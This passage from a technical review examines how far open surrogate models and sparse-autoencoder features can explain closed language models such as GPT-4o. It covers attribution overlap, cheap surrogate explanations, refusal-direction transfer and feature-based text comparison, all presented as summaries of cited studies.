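Errors are a more serious limit, because investigators often want to explain them. When a closed model was wrong and Qwen gave the same wrong answer, the two models shared 66% to 80% of their top third of sentences. When Qwen was right instead, the overlap was only 40% to 49%. Qwen can therefore help explain a closed model's mistakes, but not reliably unless it makes the same ones.

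In most of these cases, the researcher didn't need Qwen. GPT-4o returned log-probabilities, so they could have deleted the sentences and measured the effects on GPT-4o itself. A surrogate is more useful for Claude, which doesn't return log-probabilities, but the researcher still has to validate it by counting Claude's replies. Even if two models' attributions match closely, deleting sentences can't test whether GPT-4o has the attention heads that the researcher found in Llama.

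The evidence is also narrow. Chlenski and colleagues studied only tasks with a fixed set of answers, and the closed models they tested are now old. Their method reads the first answer token, so it doesn't apply to a model that reasons before answering. The study also excluded some of the prompts on which closed models were most confident, because log-probabilities were missing. A typical comparison with GPT-4.1 lost about a quarter of its deletions.

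They made one comparison that didn't involve deletion, on a task of deciding whether one text follows from another. Replacing the system prompt with more structured versions raised the average r² for predictions from 0.385 to 0.480, but the resulting changes in log-odds had an average r² of 0.092 across models. A surrogate that responds like GPT-4o to missing evidence may therefore respond quite differently from GPT-4o to new instructions.

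### Cheap explanations from smaller models

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) reached a more optimistic conclusion about surrogates in *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability*. LIME and SHAP can take 1,000 queries per explanation, so explaining 50 of GPT-4o's answers would cost over $100. To save money, the team generated the explanations from small Qwen and Llama models instead.

One method compares a small model's explanations with the expensive model's on up to 50 examples, and accepts the small model only if a statistical test indicates that its explanations have at least 90% of the fidelity of the expensive model's own. For each new prompt, the method uses the small model's explanation only if both models give the same answer. With these checks, explanations from small models reached over 90% of the fidelity of GPT-4o's own, and costs fell by up to 88%.

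This doesn't contradict the attribution r² of about 0.4, because the two studies measure fidelity differently. Liu and colleagues measure how accurately the explanation predicts the expensive model's outputs when parts of the prompt are missing. An explanation can predict most of these outputs even if its scores are wrong. For example, if 85% of the deletions leave the answer unchanged, always predicting the original answer is 85% accurate. The screening step ensures that the small model starts from the right answer.

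Liu and colleagues' practical tests are more informative. In one, they used explanations to decide which worked examples to remove from GPT-4o's prompt while keeping at least 90% of its accuracy. Averaged over eight tasks, they could remove 60% of the examples using GPT-4o's explanations, 55% using the small models' explanations, and 46% by deleting at random. They report that the small models achieved 91.7% of GPT-4o's performance, but the small models' improvement over random deletion was only about two thirds of GPT-4o's.

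In another test, the team removed examples planted to mislead GPT-4o. Its accuracy on three tasks was then 90.7% to 94.0% when explanations from small models guided the removal, 91.5% to 94.2% when its own explanations did, and 79.6% to 88.4% when examples were removed at random. The small models were almost as good as GPT-4o for choosing which examples to remove, although their scores may have differed from its own.

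### Do internal findings carry over?

Experiments on pairs of open models can show how often findings about internal mechanisms transfer. In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) tested 110 ordered pairs drawn from 11 models. For each pair, they ran both models on the same prompts and fitted a linear map from the first model's activations to the second's. They found a direction that causes refusals in the first model, passed it through the map and added the result to the second model's activations.

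They measured recovery, the share of the second model's own steering effect that the transferred direction reproduced:

recovery = (effect of the transferred direction − baseline) / (effect of the model's own direction − baseline)

A map fitted to 5,400 ordinary questions gave 54% recovery. Adding 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts raised this to 102%. A map fitted only to school mathematics problems gave 2%, and random directions recovered at most 1%. The prompts used to fit the map therefore have to include the kind on which the direction operates.

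This is good evidence that many models have corresponding directions for refusal, and it makes a similar direction in GPT-4o more likely. But fitting the map requires the second model's activations, so nobody outside OpenAI can calculate that direction or check that it works. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026) has the same requirement, because it learns to transfer a circuit by changing the second model's activations.

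Other findings may transfer less well. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) measured how similar different models' activations were on the same inputs, using a score with a maximum of 1. The score was 0.875 in the layers before the decision and 0.274 after it. The paper infers that findings about how models process input should generalise, while findings about reasoning in late layers probably won't. But as with attention, similar activations don't guarantee a shared mechanism, so the prediction about input processing needs its own test.

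Circuits often fail to transfer even between variants of the same task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compares circuits for pairs of task variants by testing each circuit on the other variant's prompts. Both circuits worked in only 43 of 136 pairs, and only one worked in 86. Anyone claiming that GPT-4o shares a circuit with Llama has to account for this variation as well as the differences between the models.

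### Reading a closed model's text with an open model

Researchers can also run a closed model's text through an open model and record which of the open model's features activate. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used Llama 3.3 70B as the open model, with a sparse autoencoder of 65,536 features. They recorded each feature's highest activation on any token in a document, then compared how often each feature appeared in different models' answers to the same 1,000 prompts.

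The method showed that Grok-4 clarified ambiguous questions more often than nine other leading models did. It also showed that OpenAI's models changed gradually from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5, for example by discussing trade-offs more. Another language model checked the answers for these patterns. The method revealed larger differences than asking a language model to compare the answers, and it used one-eighth to one-half as many tokens to generate hypotheses.

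These features describe the text, as Jiang and colleagues make clear, and not the state of the model that wrote it. The autoencoder reads Llama's activations, which depend only on the text and on Llama. If GPT-5 and a person write the same sentence, the features are identical. In the notation used earlier for mutual information, if S is the closed model's internal state, T its text and F the features, then

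I(S; F) ≤ I(S; T)

because the state can affect the features only through the text. An open model may make a pattern in the text easier to notice, but it can't recover anything about the state that the text doesn't contain.

Feature labels make it easy to mistake a property of the text for a property of the closed model that wrote it. Suppose a closed model truthfully writes "The sign is lying, because the museum is open today". A feature for deception might become active in Llama when it processes that sentence, but that would be no evidence that the closed model was deceiving anyone. Similarly, the study's feature labelled "model is stuck in repetitive output loop" could respond to repetitive text whoever wrote it.

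Such features may be best at describing text. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) points out that researchers have mostly relied on easily recognised patterns in text to show that features are interpretable, and *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses them to detect AI-written text.

The descriptions can still lead to experiments on the model itself. In the training data for Tulu 3, an open model, Jiang and colleagues found that features for mathematics and lists in the prompt tended to appear with a feature for hope in the answer. The cause was the phrase "I hope it is correct", which followed many mathematics problems. They then tested Tulu on new prompts and found that it had learned to add the phrase, especially when a problem had several parts and a named character, and sometimes even when the question was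 about programming.
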